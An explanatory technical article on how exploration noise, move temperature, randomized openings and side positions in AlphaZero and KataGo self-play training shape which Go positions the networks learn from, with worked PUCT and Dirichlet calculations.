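# Exploration noise and varied starting positions in self-play training, and the positions they miss

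## How self-play programs learn, and why the positions they train on matter

Self-play is a training method in which a game-playing program plays both sides of a game and learns from the record. It became widely known through Go, an East Asian board game that computers mastered much later than chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, began its training with 30 million positions from expert human play (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human play. It started from random moves and the rules alone, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese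 chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. KataGo, an open-source Go program that Wu (2020) described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, uses the same approach with a fraction of the computation.

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, called the program its own teacher. It trains only on the positions it reaches in its own games, because nobody supplies any others.

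### Go in brief

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White also receives komi, typically 7.5 points, as compensation for moving second.

A group is a set of stones of one colour that connect along the lines of the grid. A liberty is an empty point directly next to a group. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty, which removes all its stones from the board. An eye is an empty point or small area that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes cannot be captured, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A ko is a shape in which the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the rules forbid the immediate recapture. A joseki is an established sequence of moves in a corner.

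### One cycle of training

Take a position $s$ somewhere in an AlphaZero self-play game. A neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$ receives the position and outputs two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ is the policy prior, the probability that the network gives each legal move before any search. The value estimate $v$ is a number from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win).

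The program runs a Monte Carlo tree search before choosing a move, rather than playing directly from $\mathbf{p}$. The search grows a tree of possible continuations from $s$. Each pass starts at $s$, the root, and steps down the tree one move at a time until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once, and the search adds it to the tree. The search then carries the value back up the path, updating the average for every move along the way and adding one to its visit count. AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 such passes for each move of a self-play game, and AlphaZero made 800.

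When the search stops, the visit counts at the root become a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$$

$N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$. The sign $\propto$ means "in proportion to", so the program calculates the right-hand side for every legal move and divides each value by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent contains $\tau$, the move temperature, which controls how often the program plays something other than the most visited move. The program picks a move at random with the probabilities in $\pi$, and then the same network is used to pick the other side's move in the same way.

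At the end of the game, the rules give a result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. The program stores every position of the game as a triple $(s, \pi, z)$, with $z$ given from the perspective of the player to move. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) notes that the policy target $\pi$ is ready as soon as each search ends, while the value target $z$ has to wait for the end of the game. A game of 200 moves also gives 200 policy targets but only one result, which is copied onto all 200 positions. Wu describes value training as highly data-limited for this reason. If a kind of position appears in only a few games, its value estimate is based on only a few results.

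Training then adjusts $\theta$ on a sample of stored positions, and the adjusted network plays the next games. AlphaGo Zero sampled uniformly from the latest 500,000 games. Each new network also played 400 games against the current best one and was promoted if it won more than 55 per cent. KataGo uses a similar but lighter test, which requires at least 100 wins out of 200, while AlphaZero has no test and always uses the latest parameters. These tests compare closely related networks, so a misjudgement that both share will seldom decide the match.

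### How the search divides its visits

Go programs of this family choose the next move to visit by a rule called PUCT. At each position on the way down the tree, the search takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average of the value estimates the search has collected below move $a$. $P(s,a)$ is that move's policy prior, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that weights the second term; KataGo uses 1.1. The number under the square root is the total visits to all moves from $s$. The second term is large for a move with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as the search visits that move more.

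Suppose the search has made 16 visits from a position, divided among three candidate moves. The numbers are invented, with KataGo's constant.

| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $N$ | Average value $Q$ | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.237 | 0.337 |
| B | 0.25 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.275 | 0.355 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.110 | 0.010 |

For B the second term is 1.1 × 0.25 × 4 / 4 = 0.275. B has the highest total and gets the next visit, although A has the better average. If the network evaluates the new position below B at −0.12, B's average drops to 0.03 and its total to about 0.26, while A's total rises slightly to 0.34, so the search returns to A. If the search stopped before that visit, with counts of 12, 4 and 1, the move probabilities at $\tau = 1$ would be roughly 71, 24 and 6 per cent.

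Now add a fourth move with a prior of 0.001 and no visits. In AlphaGo Zero an unvisited move starts with $Q = 0$, so even after 800 visits elsewhere its total is only 1.1 × 0.001 × √800, or 0.03. A's average alone is 0.10. Unless that average collapses, the search never looks at the fourth move at all. A typical Go position offers around 250 moves, and once a network has learned to favour a handful of them, many of the others will have priors about this small. (AlphaZero's designers mix random weights, called Dirichlet noise, into the priors at the root so that such moves have some chance of a visit.)

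### What the network learns from the record

The AlphaZero loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z - v)^2$ penalizes the value estimate for differing from the result. If the network gave $v = 0.10$, the term is 1.21 if the player lost and 0.81 if the player won. The term $-\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}$ is the negative sum of each move's search probability times the logarithm of its prior, and it is smallest when the priors match the search probabilities. The last term discourages large parameters, and its small constant $c$ is unrelated to $c_{\text{puct}}$. KataGo's loss uses a different formula for the result and also includes terms for the final score and the ownership of each point.

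In the example with three moves, the policy term is 0.754, and a prior that matched the search perfectly would lower it only to 0.753. Training on this search would barely change the prior, because the 17 visits mostly reproduced the prior that directed them. Wu notes more generally that when all moves have equal values, PUCT divides its visits roughly in proportion to the priors, and that a search needs a fairly large number of visits before it departs much from them. Any correction has to come from the value estimates, whose accuracy is limited by the games used to train them.

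### The training distribution

Training does not minimize the loss on every position that Go allows. It minimizes an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\,[\,l(s)\,]$$

where $d$ is the training distribution, that is, how often each kind of position occurs in the data. A position that never occurs contributes nothing to the average, however badly the network misjudges it. The network's own games generate $d$, so each change in the network's preferences also changes what it will train on next. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, describes self-play methods as ones that teach themselves which examples to learn from.

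This happened during AlphaGo Zero's training. About 10 hours in, the corner sequence it played most often contained a weak move. By 47 hours, it most often played an invasion at the corner's 3-3 point, a sequence common among professionals, and it later moved on to a new variation of that sequence. Each iteration added 25,000 games and training drew on the latest 500,000, so a sequence that the program stopped playing would be gone from the data after 20 iterations. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero did not suffer from the forgetting that earlier work had led people to expect. However, they judged this by playing strength in games between versions of the program, which provide little evidence about positions that no version still enters.

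If every game started from the empty board, the program always played its most visited move and nothing in the search were random, an iteration of 25,000 games would contain the same game 25,000 times. AlphaGo Zero avoided this by adding noise at the root and by drawing its first 30 moves at random in proportion to their visits, which its designers say ensures a diverse set of positions. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, counted the distinct positions that AlphaZero visited at each depth of Connect Four, a much smaller game. The curve bends abruptly downward at the tenth move, where their version stopped drawing moves at random. Starting every game from the same position also skews the data towards the opening. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) calls opening positions "greatly over-represented".

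Even so, self-play isn't narrow by human standards. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings without help and played each frequently in training, in proportions that changed as it improved. But these are sound openings that strong players on both sides would choose anyway.

No program could visit all of the roughly $10^{170}$ legal positions in Go. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go. Even if every game had lasted 722 moves, the limit in AlphaGo Zero, they would have contained only about $1.5 \times 10^{10}$ positions. Almost every position in a new game is therefore new to the network. It plays well by generalizing from similar positions, so its play depends on whether the training data contain any that are similar enough.

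*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) checks AlphaZero's value estimates throughout a game tree small enough to enumerate. The errors were largest on positions that training had visited rarely or never. In many cases the policy prior picked the winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss. The result fits the argument well, but it is a correlation in a small game. Rare positions may also be harder, and the plot alone cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

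A program needs to judge more positions than it reaches in self-play. Its search evaluates many positions that never occur in the game, and it relies on those estimates to choose its moves. Against another player, it also controls only half the moves, so its opponent can steer the game into positions it would not have chosen. Widening the training data has a drawback, though. Trudeau and Bowling point out that random moves make the games weaker, so the results stored in $z$ describe weaker play and learning slows down.

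*Search-contempt* (2025) proposes a modified tree search that steers self-play toward positions the network evaluates wrongly. In a chess example from the paper, ordinary PUCT search avoids a slightly tricky position, so normal self-play would leave it out of the data. The modified search enters the position, and the network's estimate does not come close to the true value until one position later. This is a single example chosen to support the paper's case, but any search that relies on a mistaken estimate can avoid the games that would correct it.

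Random variation in self-play starts from the program's own preferences and occasionally departs from them, and after each departure both sides return to playing moves they consider good. An opponent that wants a particular kind of position can choose every move to reach it, including moves that look poor to the program and that self-play would rarely produce. People and programs have beaten very strong Go programs this way, most famously with the cyclic attack, in which the program misjudges a group that forms a closed ring. The question is why noise, random moves and varied starting positions add so much variety close to ordinary play but still leave unlearned positions that an opponent can reach on purpose.

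## Dirichlet noise and move temperature in AlphaZero

AlphaZero took two sources of randomness from AlphaGo Zero. Dirichlet noise affects which moves the search examines, and the move temperature affects which of those moves the program plays. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a study that retrained the program to trace what it learns about chess, lists these as the two ways self-play is made more diverse. In matches against other programs, AlphaZero plays the move its search visited most.

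### How the noise changes the priors

Before each search in a self-play game, the program draws a random weight $d_a$ for every legal move and mixes it with the network's own prior $p_a$:

$$P(s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_a + \varepsilon\, d_a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.25$$

The search therefore uses a mix of 75% network prior and 25% noise. A move with a prior of 0.001 and a noise weight of 0.08 ends up with 0.021, about twenty times its original prior. A move with a prior of 0.70 and a noise weight of zero falls to 0.525.

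AlphaZero mixes the noise into the priors only at the root. Deeper in the tree, the search uses the network's priors unaltered, so it examines an unlikely move followed by replies to which the network assigns high probability. Each move of the game creates a new root, and the noise is drawn again.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which splits a total of 1 at random among $n$ moves. Every move has the same average share, $1/n$, whatever its prior. A single number $\alpha$, the concentration, sets how even the split is. All the shares are close to $1/n$ when $\alpha$ is large, but when it is small, nearly all of the total goes to a few moves, which vary from draw to draw.

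Silver and colleagues used concentrations of 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, scaled in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. (The main text of their paper says "in proportion", but the values plainly fall as the number of moves rises.) The reason for the scaling becomes clear from a calculation of how many moves share the noise. If $k$ moves split it equally, the squares of their weights add up to $k \times (1/k)^2 = 1/k$. So one divided by the sum of squares gives an effective number of moves, even when the split is uneven. For a Dirichlet distribution the expected sum is

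$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a d_a^2\Big] = \frac{\alpha + 1}{n\alpha + 1}$$

An empty 19 by 19 board has 361 points. With $\alpha = 0.03$, the expected sum of the squared noise weights is 1.03/11.83, or 0.087. Its reciprocal is 11.5, so the noise is concentrated on about a dozen moves. Each receives about 0.087 of the noise, which adds 0.25 × 0.087, or about 2.2 percentage points, to its prior.

With the chess value of 0.3, the noise on the same board would spread over about 84 moves and give each only 0.3 per cent. With the Go value, about two moves in a chess position with 35 legal moves would get 12 per cent each. Keeping $n\alpha$ near 10 avoids both results. In *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, Norelli (2023) made this an explicit rule for a program that plays Othello, a disc-flipping game on an 8 by 8 board. He set the concentration to 10 divided by the number of legal moves, with a maximum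 of 1.

A real draw divides the noise unevenly. In Go, about 320 of the 361 moves will typically get less than a thousandth of the noise each, while one move sometimes gets a fifth of it. "Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge", the AlphaGo Zero paper, says the noise ensures that all moves may be tried. That is true over many searches, because each has its own draw, but any one search still leaves most of the board unexplored.

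### What the search does with a noisy move

A higher prior only gets a move its first few visits. After that, whether PUCT keeps selecting the move depends mainly on how its average value compares with those of the alternatives.

For the empty board again, suppose the network concentrates its own prior on four sound moves and values each at 0, an even game. The noise falls on twelve other moves, giving each a prior of 0.022. One of these looks 0.2 worse than the sound moves on the scale from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to a 10 percentage point lower chance of winning. The search makes 800 passes, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ is KataGo's 1.1.

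Near the end of the search, the second term of the PUCT formula for the noisy move is

$$\frac{1.1 \times 0.022 \times \sqrt{800}}{1 + N} = \frac{0.68}{1 + N}$$

The four sound moves each total about 0.03, because their many visits have made their second terms small. After one visit, the noisy move totals −0.20 + 0.34 = 0.14, so the search picks it again. After two visits it totals −0.20 + 0.23 = 0.03, level with the sound moves, so it may or may not get a third. After three it totals −0.03, and the search stops picking it. The noisy move therefore gets two or three of the 800 visits.

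The same calculation for other values shows how much depends on the value estimate:

| Value of the noisy move compared with the sound moves | Visits out of 800 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 better | about 550 |
| equal | 22 |
| 0.05 worse | 8 |
| 0.1 worse | 5 |
| 0.2 worse | 2 or 3 |
| 0.4 worse | 1 |

Noise works very well when the network gives a move too low a prior but evaluates the resulting position correctly. One visit is enough to find the good value, most of the later visits then go to that move, and the next round of training raises its prior sharply. But noise does very little if the value estimate is wrong. The first visit evaluates the position after the move, and the second usually evaluates one reply. If the move's merit only shows ten moves later, two or three visits won't reveal it.

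Plaat puts the exploration constant of the AlphaGo programs at around 4 to 5, which would give the move in this example seven or eight visits rather than two or three, still only 1 per cent of the search. At the example's original, lower constant, a move that drew a fifth of the noise, giving it a prior of 5 per cent, would get about six visits.

A longer search also weakens the effect of the noise. With AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 passes, the move that looks 0.2 worse gets four visits, so doubling the search does not raise its share. With 50 passes, each of the twelve noisy moves would get one visit, and together they would take about a quarter of the search. *BRExIt* (2022), which describes a training method that models the opponent, gives this as its reason for leaving out Dirichlet noise. Over many hundreds of passes, evaluations from deeper in the tree outweigh the noise, but its search makes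 only 50.

### From visits to moves played

Once the search ends, the program raises each move's visit count to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and picks a move with probability proportional to the result. At $\tau = 1$, a move with twice the visits of another is twice as likely to be picked. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is four times as likely, and as $\tau$ approaches 0, the probability of picking the most visited move approaches 1. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even.

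In the example, we assume that each of the four sound moves gets 194 visits and, to keep the sums simple, that all twelve noisy moves look 0.2 worse and get 2 visits each.

| Temperature | Chance of one particular noisy move | Chance of any of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| near 0 | 0 | 0 |

AlphaGo Zero set the temperature $\tau$ to 1 for the first 30 moves of each game and near 0 for the rest. The AlphaZero preprint says only that the program selects moves in proportion to their visit counts, and refers to AlphaGo Zero for settings it does not specify. Trudeau and Bowling describe AlphaZero as sampling only the first $k$ moves, and Norelli's Othello program sampled the first 20.

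At 3 per cent a move, a Go game would contain about one noisy move among its first 30. Both players then return to moves that the search rates as sound, so the rest of the game explores what follows from one opening mistake. From move 31 onwards, the program still adds noise to every search, but in the example a move that looks 0.2 worse can no longer be played. Noise can change the game only if it makes a different move the most visited, which requires the search to value that move at least about as highly as the favourite.

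If the search visits a move but the program does not play it, the position after that move never occurs in the game, so the program stores no result for it. The move appears in the training data only as a tiny entry in the move probabilities for the previous position.

A particular unpopular move gets few games. Any given point on the empty board is among the favoured dozen in about 3 per cent of draws. In those draws, if the point looks 0.2 worse, the program plays it 0.25 per cent of the time. In one of AlphaGo Zero's iterations of 25,000 games, about two games would open on that point, or around 16 counting the rotations and reflections of the board. These games accumulate over hundreds of iterations, but they need only one unpopular move from a position that occurs in every game. A position that takes several such moves to reach is far rarer, because the small chances multiply.

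*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which trains a chess network to play without search, calls the move number a coarse proxy for whether a position is settled. It sets the temperature equal to the entropy of the network's predicted chances of a win, draw and loss, rather than using a fixed cut-off. Entropy measures how uncertain the prediction is. With natural logarithms, three equal chances give a temperature of 1.1, while a 98 per cent chance of a win and 1 per cent each for a draw and a loss give 0.11. This allows variety late in the game if the outcome is still open, but it also lowers the temperature in positions where the network is confident and wrong.

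### The cost of more randomness

If two visits are too few, the obvious fix is to add more randomness. Trudeau and Bowling explain that more random play takes the program through a wider range of positions, and that training on the results from those positions makes the value estimates that guide the search more accurate. But they add that the value network then learns who wins when both sides make occasional random mistakes, and the policy network learns to copy searches that the noise has distorted.

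In the second table, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the share of noisy moves from 3 to 23 per cent. At that rate, around seven of the first 30 moves in every game would lose 0.2 each. A mistake at move 25 also affects the result the program stores for all 24 earlier positions, even if the play in them was perfect.

In chess, too little randomness is also a problem, because good play leads to draws. *Search-contempt* reports self-play games at several temperatures, with 1,000 visits per move. At a low temperature, the games were high quality but mostly drawn. At a higher temperature, wins and losses together were about as common as draws, but the quality of play was lower. The network learns little about which mistakes lose from a draw between two sound players, so some loss of quality may be worth accepting. However, a more even mix of results does not show that the games reached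 unfamiliar kinds of position.

AlphaZero manages this trade-off with the temperature $\tau$, the number of sampled moves $k$, and the noise share $\varepsilon$. Trudeau and Bowling point out that the program learns weak play if any of these is very large. They see this as the reason sampling stops after the opening, so the program explores little in the later parts of a game. They propose starting some games from stored positions, which gives variety late in the game without a long run of random moves to get there.

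Danihelka's team at DeepMind found evidence that the benefits of some random play outweigh its drawbacks. In their experiments on a 9 by 9 board, programs trained better when they sampled early moves in proportion to their visit counts. Their work mainly targeted Dirichlet noise.

### Gumbel AlphaZero

Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, object that Dirichlet noise gives no guarantee of a better policy. They ask that a search should choose moves at least as good, on average, as moves drawn straight from the prior:

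$$\mathbb{E}[q(A)] \ge \sum_a p(a)\, q(a)$$

Here $q(a)$ is the true value of move $a$ and $A$ is the move chosen after the search.

A search that examines only the moves with the highest priors can fail this test. In the paper's example, three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Sampling a move from the prior gives an average value of 0.2. A search that spends its only two visits on the two most likely moves never tries the third and scores 0. Dirichlet noise would sometimes bring in the third move, but it can also do harm. If the network already puts all its prior on the best move, noise can only shift visits to other moves, and the network then trains on the distorted counts.

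Their replacement, Gumbel AlphaZero, works in three steps.

1. For every move, the program draws a random number $g(a)$ from the Gumbel distribution and adds the move's log prior. It keeps the moves with the highest totals, up to 16. This is equivalent to drawing 16 different moves one after another in proportion to their priors.
2. It divides the visits among these moves by Sequential Halving. With 200 visits and 16 moves, each move first gets three visits and the program drops the worse half. The remaining eight get about six more each, then four moves get 12 each, and the last two get 25 each.
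3. From the moves that remain, it selects the one with the highest sum of $g(a)$, the log prior and a term that increases with the estimated value.

The proof that this meets the test is short if a visit reveals a move's true value. Without the value term, the move with the highest total would be a draw from the prior. If adding the value term changes which move has the highest total, the new move must have a higher value, because nothing else in the sum has changed. So the chosen move is never worse than the draw it replaces, but this is guaranteed only if the values are correct.

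The gains were largest in very short searches. On the 9 by 9 board, MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, failed to learn with 16 or fewer visits per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full board, with 400 visits, the Gumbel version did at least as well as MuZero. Danihelka and colleagues say that AlphaZero works well with many visits. They also found that considering only four moves at the root slowed learning.

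The change has mixed effects on coverage. In the earlier example, the four sound moves would almost always be among the 16. If the other 357 moves had equal priors, each would have about a 3 per cent chance of taking one of the other 12 places, much the same as its chance of being among the dozen that receive Dirichlet noise. With 400 visits, however, a chosen move receives six in the first round, even if the first visit looks bad. During training, Gumbel MuZero still samples its first 30 moves in proportion to visits, so a move dropped after that round has about a 1.5 per cent chance of being played, compared with 0.25 per cent in the Dirichlet example.

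However, the Gumbel draw depends on the prior, so a move whose prior is a hundred times lower than those of the other unpopular moves is about a hundred times less likely to be considered. Dirichlet noise is independent of the prior, so it offers a better chance of a first visit to a move that the network has learned to give a very low prior.

Neither method helps much if the value estimate is wrong. Sequential Halving drops a misjudged move after the first round, much as PUCT stops visiting it, and the guarantee does not cover this case. Games also still start from the same position and sample moves only in the opening. These limits are not defects for Gumbel AlphaZero's purpose, which is to learn more from short searches.

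### The claim that noise secures coverage

Plaat's textbook gives the usual explanation of how AlphaGo Zero learns without getting stuck in a narrow set of games. The program plays a very large number of games, and its tree search adds to the quality and diversity of the positions. The search's exploration term should ensure that the program covers enough unexplored parts of the game, and Dirichlet noise at the root and a high exploration constant strengthen this effect. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* says only that the noise is meant to encourage diverse games.

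The worked example supports much of this. Over many games, the noise leads the search to consider every legal move at the root, including moves with priors so low that PUCT alone would never visit them. When the value estimate is sound, the noise quickly corrects a prior that is too low. KataGo goes further and forces extra visits to moves that the noise has favoured. Noise and temperature together keep the program from repeating the same game, and they give the network many examples of play one mistake away from its usual openings. Plaat is writing about stable training, which may need only this kind of variety.

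The example does not support the broader idea that exploration in the search will cover the unexplored parts of the game. A position enters the training data with a result only when the program plays the move that leads to it, not when the search visits it. Whether the program plays that move depends mainly on the value estimate, and after the opening almost entirely. If the network wrongly rates a kind of position as bad for the player who enters it, the search gives the move into it two or three visits, the program rarely plays that move, and few games produce results that could correct the mistake.

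## Randomized openings and branched games in KataGo

AlphaZero plays only moves that received visits in its search. KataGo also plays some moves without searching first, and it sometimes branches off from a game to try an alternative. An appendix to Wu's paper lists these methods and how often each is used. Wu wanted KataGo to be useful for analysing amateur games, which contain handicaps, odd openings and mistakes by both players that strong self-play would never produce. The frequencies are for the paper's main training run, which took 19 days and produced 4.2 million games and about 241 million training samples, or about 57 per game.

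### Rules, komi, handicaps and board sizes

KataGo randomizes the conditions of each game. The network receives the rules and komi along with the position, so a single network learns to play under all of them.

KataGo's training games vary two rules. Half of the games forbid a move that recreates any earlier arrangement of stones, while the other half forbid it only if the same player would also be next to move. Separately, half of the games allow a player to fill the last liberty of their own group. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of attacks on KataGo, reports that training also varied the scoring. No set of rules was more common in training than a modified form of Tromp-Taylor, a short formal version of Go's rules, which the study used for its matches.

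KataGo draws komi from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, rounded to a whole or half point. In 5 per cent of games the standard deviation is 10, so in about 1.6 per cent of all games komi is more than 10 points away from 7 and one player starts well behind. Wu remarks elsewhere in the paper that strong players who are losing look for complications. These games may therefore contain kinds of fighting that an even game would not, though he does not test this.

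Another 5 per cent of games are handicap games, in which Black gets extra moves at the start, up to three on the full board. The program samples these moves from the policy prior. In nine out of ten of these games, it also uses the network's predicted final score to adjust the komi and make the game even.

KataGo played 37.5 per cent of its games on the full 19 by 19 board in the first two days and 50 per cent after that. The rest used boards from 9 by 9 to 18 by 18, with larger boards more common. In the later period, about 9 per cent of games were on an 18 by 18 board and 1 per cent on a 9 by 9.

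All this makes the network competent in a wide range of games, but each game still consists mostly of moves that the program rates highly under that game's conditions. A change of komi might lead it to choose a riskier invasion, but doesn't lead it to build a shape that it rates as useless at every komi.

### The opening and the move temperature

KataGo plays the first $r$ moves of a game straight from the policy prior, with no search and no added noise. It draws $r$ from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.04 times the number of points on the board:

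$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 0.04 \times 19^2 \approx 14$$

On a 9 by 9 board, the mean is about 3 moves. The exponential distribution is skewed, so half of the openings on the full board last 10 moves or fewer, but one in eight lasts more than 30.

Suppose the network puts 98 per cent of its prior on sensible moves and spreads the other 2 per cent over the rest of the board. About a quarter of 14-move openings would then include at least one of the unpopular moves. No search filters out these moves, so the openings are a more direct source of odd positions than AlphaZero's noise. But the chance of playing a move still depends on its prior, so a move with a prior of one in a million would be chosen only about once in a million tries.

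After the opening, KataGo runs a search on each turn and picks a move according to the visit counts and the move temperature. The temperature starts at 0.8 and falls towards 0.2, with the gap halving every 19 turns on the full board. The table gives the chance of playing an alternative move as a percentage of the chance of playing the most visited one.

| Turn | Temperature | Alternative with half the visits | Alternative with a tenth of the visits |
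|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 42% | 5.6% |
| 19 | 0.50 | 25% | 1% |
| 38 | 0.35 | 14% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 4% | 0.002% |

AlphaGo Zero stopped sampling moves after the first 30. KataGo keeps varying its play until the end of the game, but by turn 100 it chooses almost entirely among moves that its search rates as close to equal. Wu describes the effect as essentially the same as AlphaZero's sampling of early moves, but smoother and scaled to the size of the board.

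### Fast and full searches

Training the policy requires long searches, and training the value estimate requires many finished games. With a fixed amount of computing time, longer searches mean fewer games.

Wu's solution is playout cap randomization ("playout" is his word for a visit). KataGo runs a full search of 600 visits on a random quarter of turns and records those positions for training. On the other turns it runs a fast search of 100 visits and records nothing. After two days, Wu raised the limits to 1,000 and 200.

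The average turn therefore costs 225 visits at first:

$$0.25 \times 600 + 0.75 \times 100 = 225$$

For the same computation, KataGo plays about 2.7 times as many games as it would with 600 visits on every turn. It runs three fast searches for every full one, so each recorded position takes 900 visits and the program collects two thirds as many policy samples. Wu accepts that loss to get more game results.

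KataGo uses the same Dirichlet noise as AlphaZero, except that the concentration rises as the number of legal moves falls. It also flattens the root priors slightly, using a temperature of 1.03. When noise is on, the search assumes that an unvisited move at the root is as good as the current position on average. Deeper in the tree, it lowers this estimate by up to 0.2, which makes it less likely to try new moves.

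However, Wu turns off the noise and the other exploratory settings in fast searches to make those moves as strong as possible. The specification suggests, though he does not say so, that noise has no influence on three quarters of the searched moves in a game. Noise affects every recorded search, so it helps shape what the policy learns, but it has much less influence on which positions the games reach.

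### Forced playouts and policy target pruning

In informal tests, Wu found that full searches still dropped good noisy moves whose first evaluation looked bad. He therefore sets a minimum number of visits for every root move that has had at least one:

$$n_{\text{forced}}(a) = \sqrt{k\,P(a)\sum_b N(b)}, \qquad k = 2$$

$P(a)$ is the prior after the noise is mixed in, and the sum is the total number of visits so far. Whenever a move has fewer visits than this minimum, the search visits it next, whatever its value.

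In the AlphaZero example, a search of 800 visits gave two or three to each of the twelve noisy moves, which looked 0.2 worse than the four sound ones. With their prior of 0.022, the minimum is now

$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.022 \times 800} = 5.9$$

so the move gets six. That is enough to look at a reply or two and some of what follows, but still not much further. The square root keeps the cost down in longer searches. With a hundred times as many visits, the minimum would be only ten times as high.

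Most noisy moves really are bad, and the network would learn to copy these extra visits if they stayed in the policy target. KataGo removes them through policy target pruning:

1. It finds the most visited move and calculates its PUCT total at the end of the search.
2. From every other move, it subtracts up to $n_{\text{forced}}$ visits, stopping before the move's PUCT total would reach that of the most visited move. The value estimates stay as they were.
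3. It removes any move that is down to a single visit.

The sound moves in the example have about 182 visits each and a PUCT total of 0.032. A noisy move with six visits would have a total of 0.027 if reduced to two visits, but 0.14 if reduced to one. Pruning therefore removes four visits and leaves two, about what PUCT would have given the move anyway. A noisy move that looked 0.4 worse would drop to one visit and be removed from the target. If the forced visits had shown the move to be good, its higher value would have prevented pruning from subtracting them.

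KataGo also draws the move it plays from the pruned counts. At the opening temperature of 0.8, the chance of playing any of the twelve noisy moves would be about 4 per cent without pruning and 1.1 per cent with it. Noise applies to only a quarter of turns, so even if the temperature stayed at 0.8 for the first 30 turns, about 8 per cent of games would include one of these moves. The AlphaZero example had about one per game. (KataGo's search also values a larger winning margin, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism.)

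This second inference from the specification qualifies the claim that KataGo explores more than AlphaZero. KataGo searches moves boosted by noise for longer, but it rarely plays the ones that still look bad. Forced visits are therefore very good at helping the search recognize a strong move whose value becomes clear after a few replies, although they lead hardly any games into positions that the search continues to underrate.

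Wu compares two networks and finds that the one trained with forced playouts and pruning assigns lower prior probabilities to many bad moves near the edge of the board. KataGo samples its openings and most of its side positions from the prior, so pruning should make these moves rarer there too.

### Side positions

Most of KataGo's deliberate training against unusual moves comes from side positions. In 2.5 per cent of positions, the program tries an alternative to the move played in the game. It draws the alternative from the policy prior. In 70 per cent of cases it uses a temperature of 1, in 25 per cent a temperature of 2, and in the remaining 5 per cent an infinite temperature, which makes every legal move equally likely. It then runs a full search on the position after that move and records the result as a training sample, while the main game continues unaffected.

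The higher temperatures make a large difference. In a position with 250 legal moves, for example, five favoured moves might share nearly all of the prior, while each of the other 245 has a prior of 0.0001.

| Temperature | Share of draws | Chance of an unpopular move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 53% |
| infinite | 5% | 98% |

Overall, about one side position in five would follow an unpopular move. Most of these come from draws at a temperature of 2, because taking the square root of the priors makes a move with a prior of 0.0001 far more likely to be drawn.

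Side positions can also make up more than 2.5 per cent of the training data. If the 2.5 per cent rate applies to every turn, a 200-move game produces about 50 recorded full searches and 5 side positions. Extra moves on some branches bring the side positions to nearly 7, or about 12 per cent of the samples. So KataGo regularly trains on answering strange moves, with policy targets that come from full searches.

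The value label for a side position is weaker because KataGo doesn't play the position to the end, so there is no result to store. KataGo instead uses the search's estimate of the winning chances, and leaves out the targets for the final score and the ownership of each point.

The specification implies that the label for a side position can repeat the network's misjudgement. If the network evaluates a doomed group as safe, and the search doesn't go deep enough to find the capture, the label will also treat the group as safe, and training will reinforce the error. The label can still correct the network when a few hundred visits are enough to find the capture. This probably covers many ordinary tactical mistakes, but the label does little to correct mistakes that remain after the search.

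A side position has no game result or ownership target. The missing ownership target also matters, because Wu argues that ownership indicates which part of the board the network misjudged.

Branches are also short. KataGo continues a random quarter of them for one more move, then a quarter of those for another, and so on. The chance that a branch reaches at least $m$ moves is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{m-1}$$

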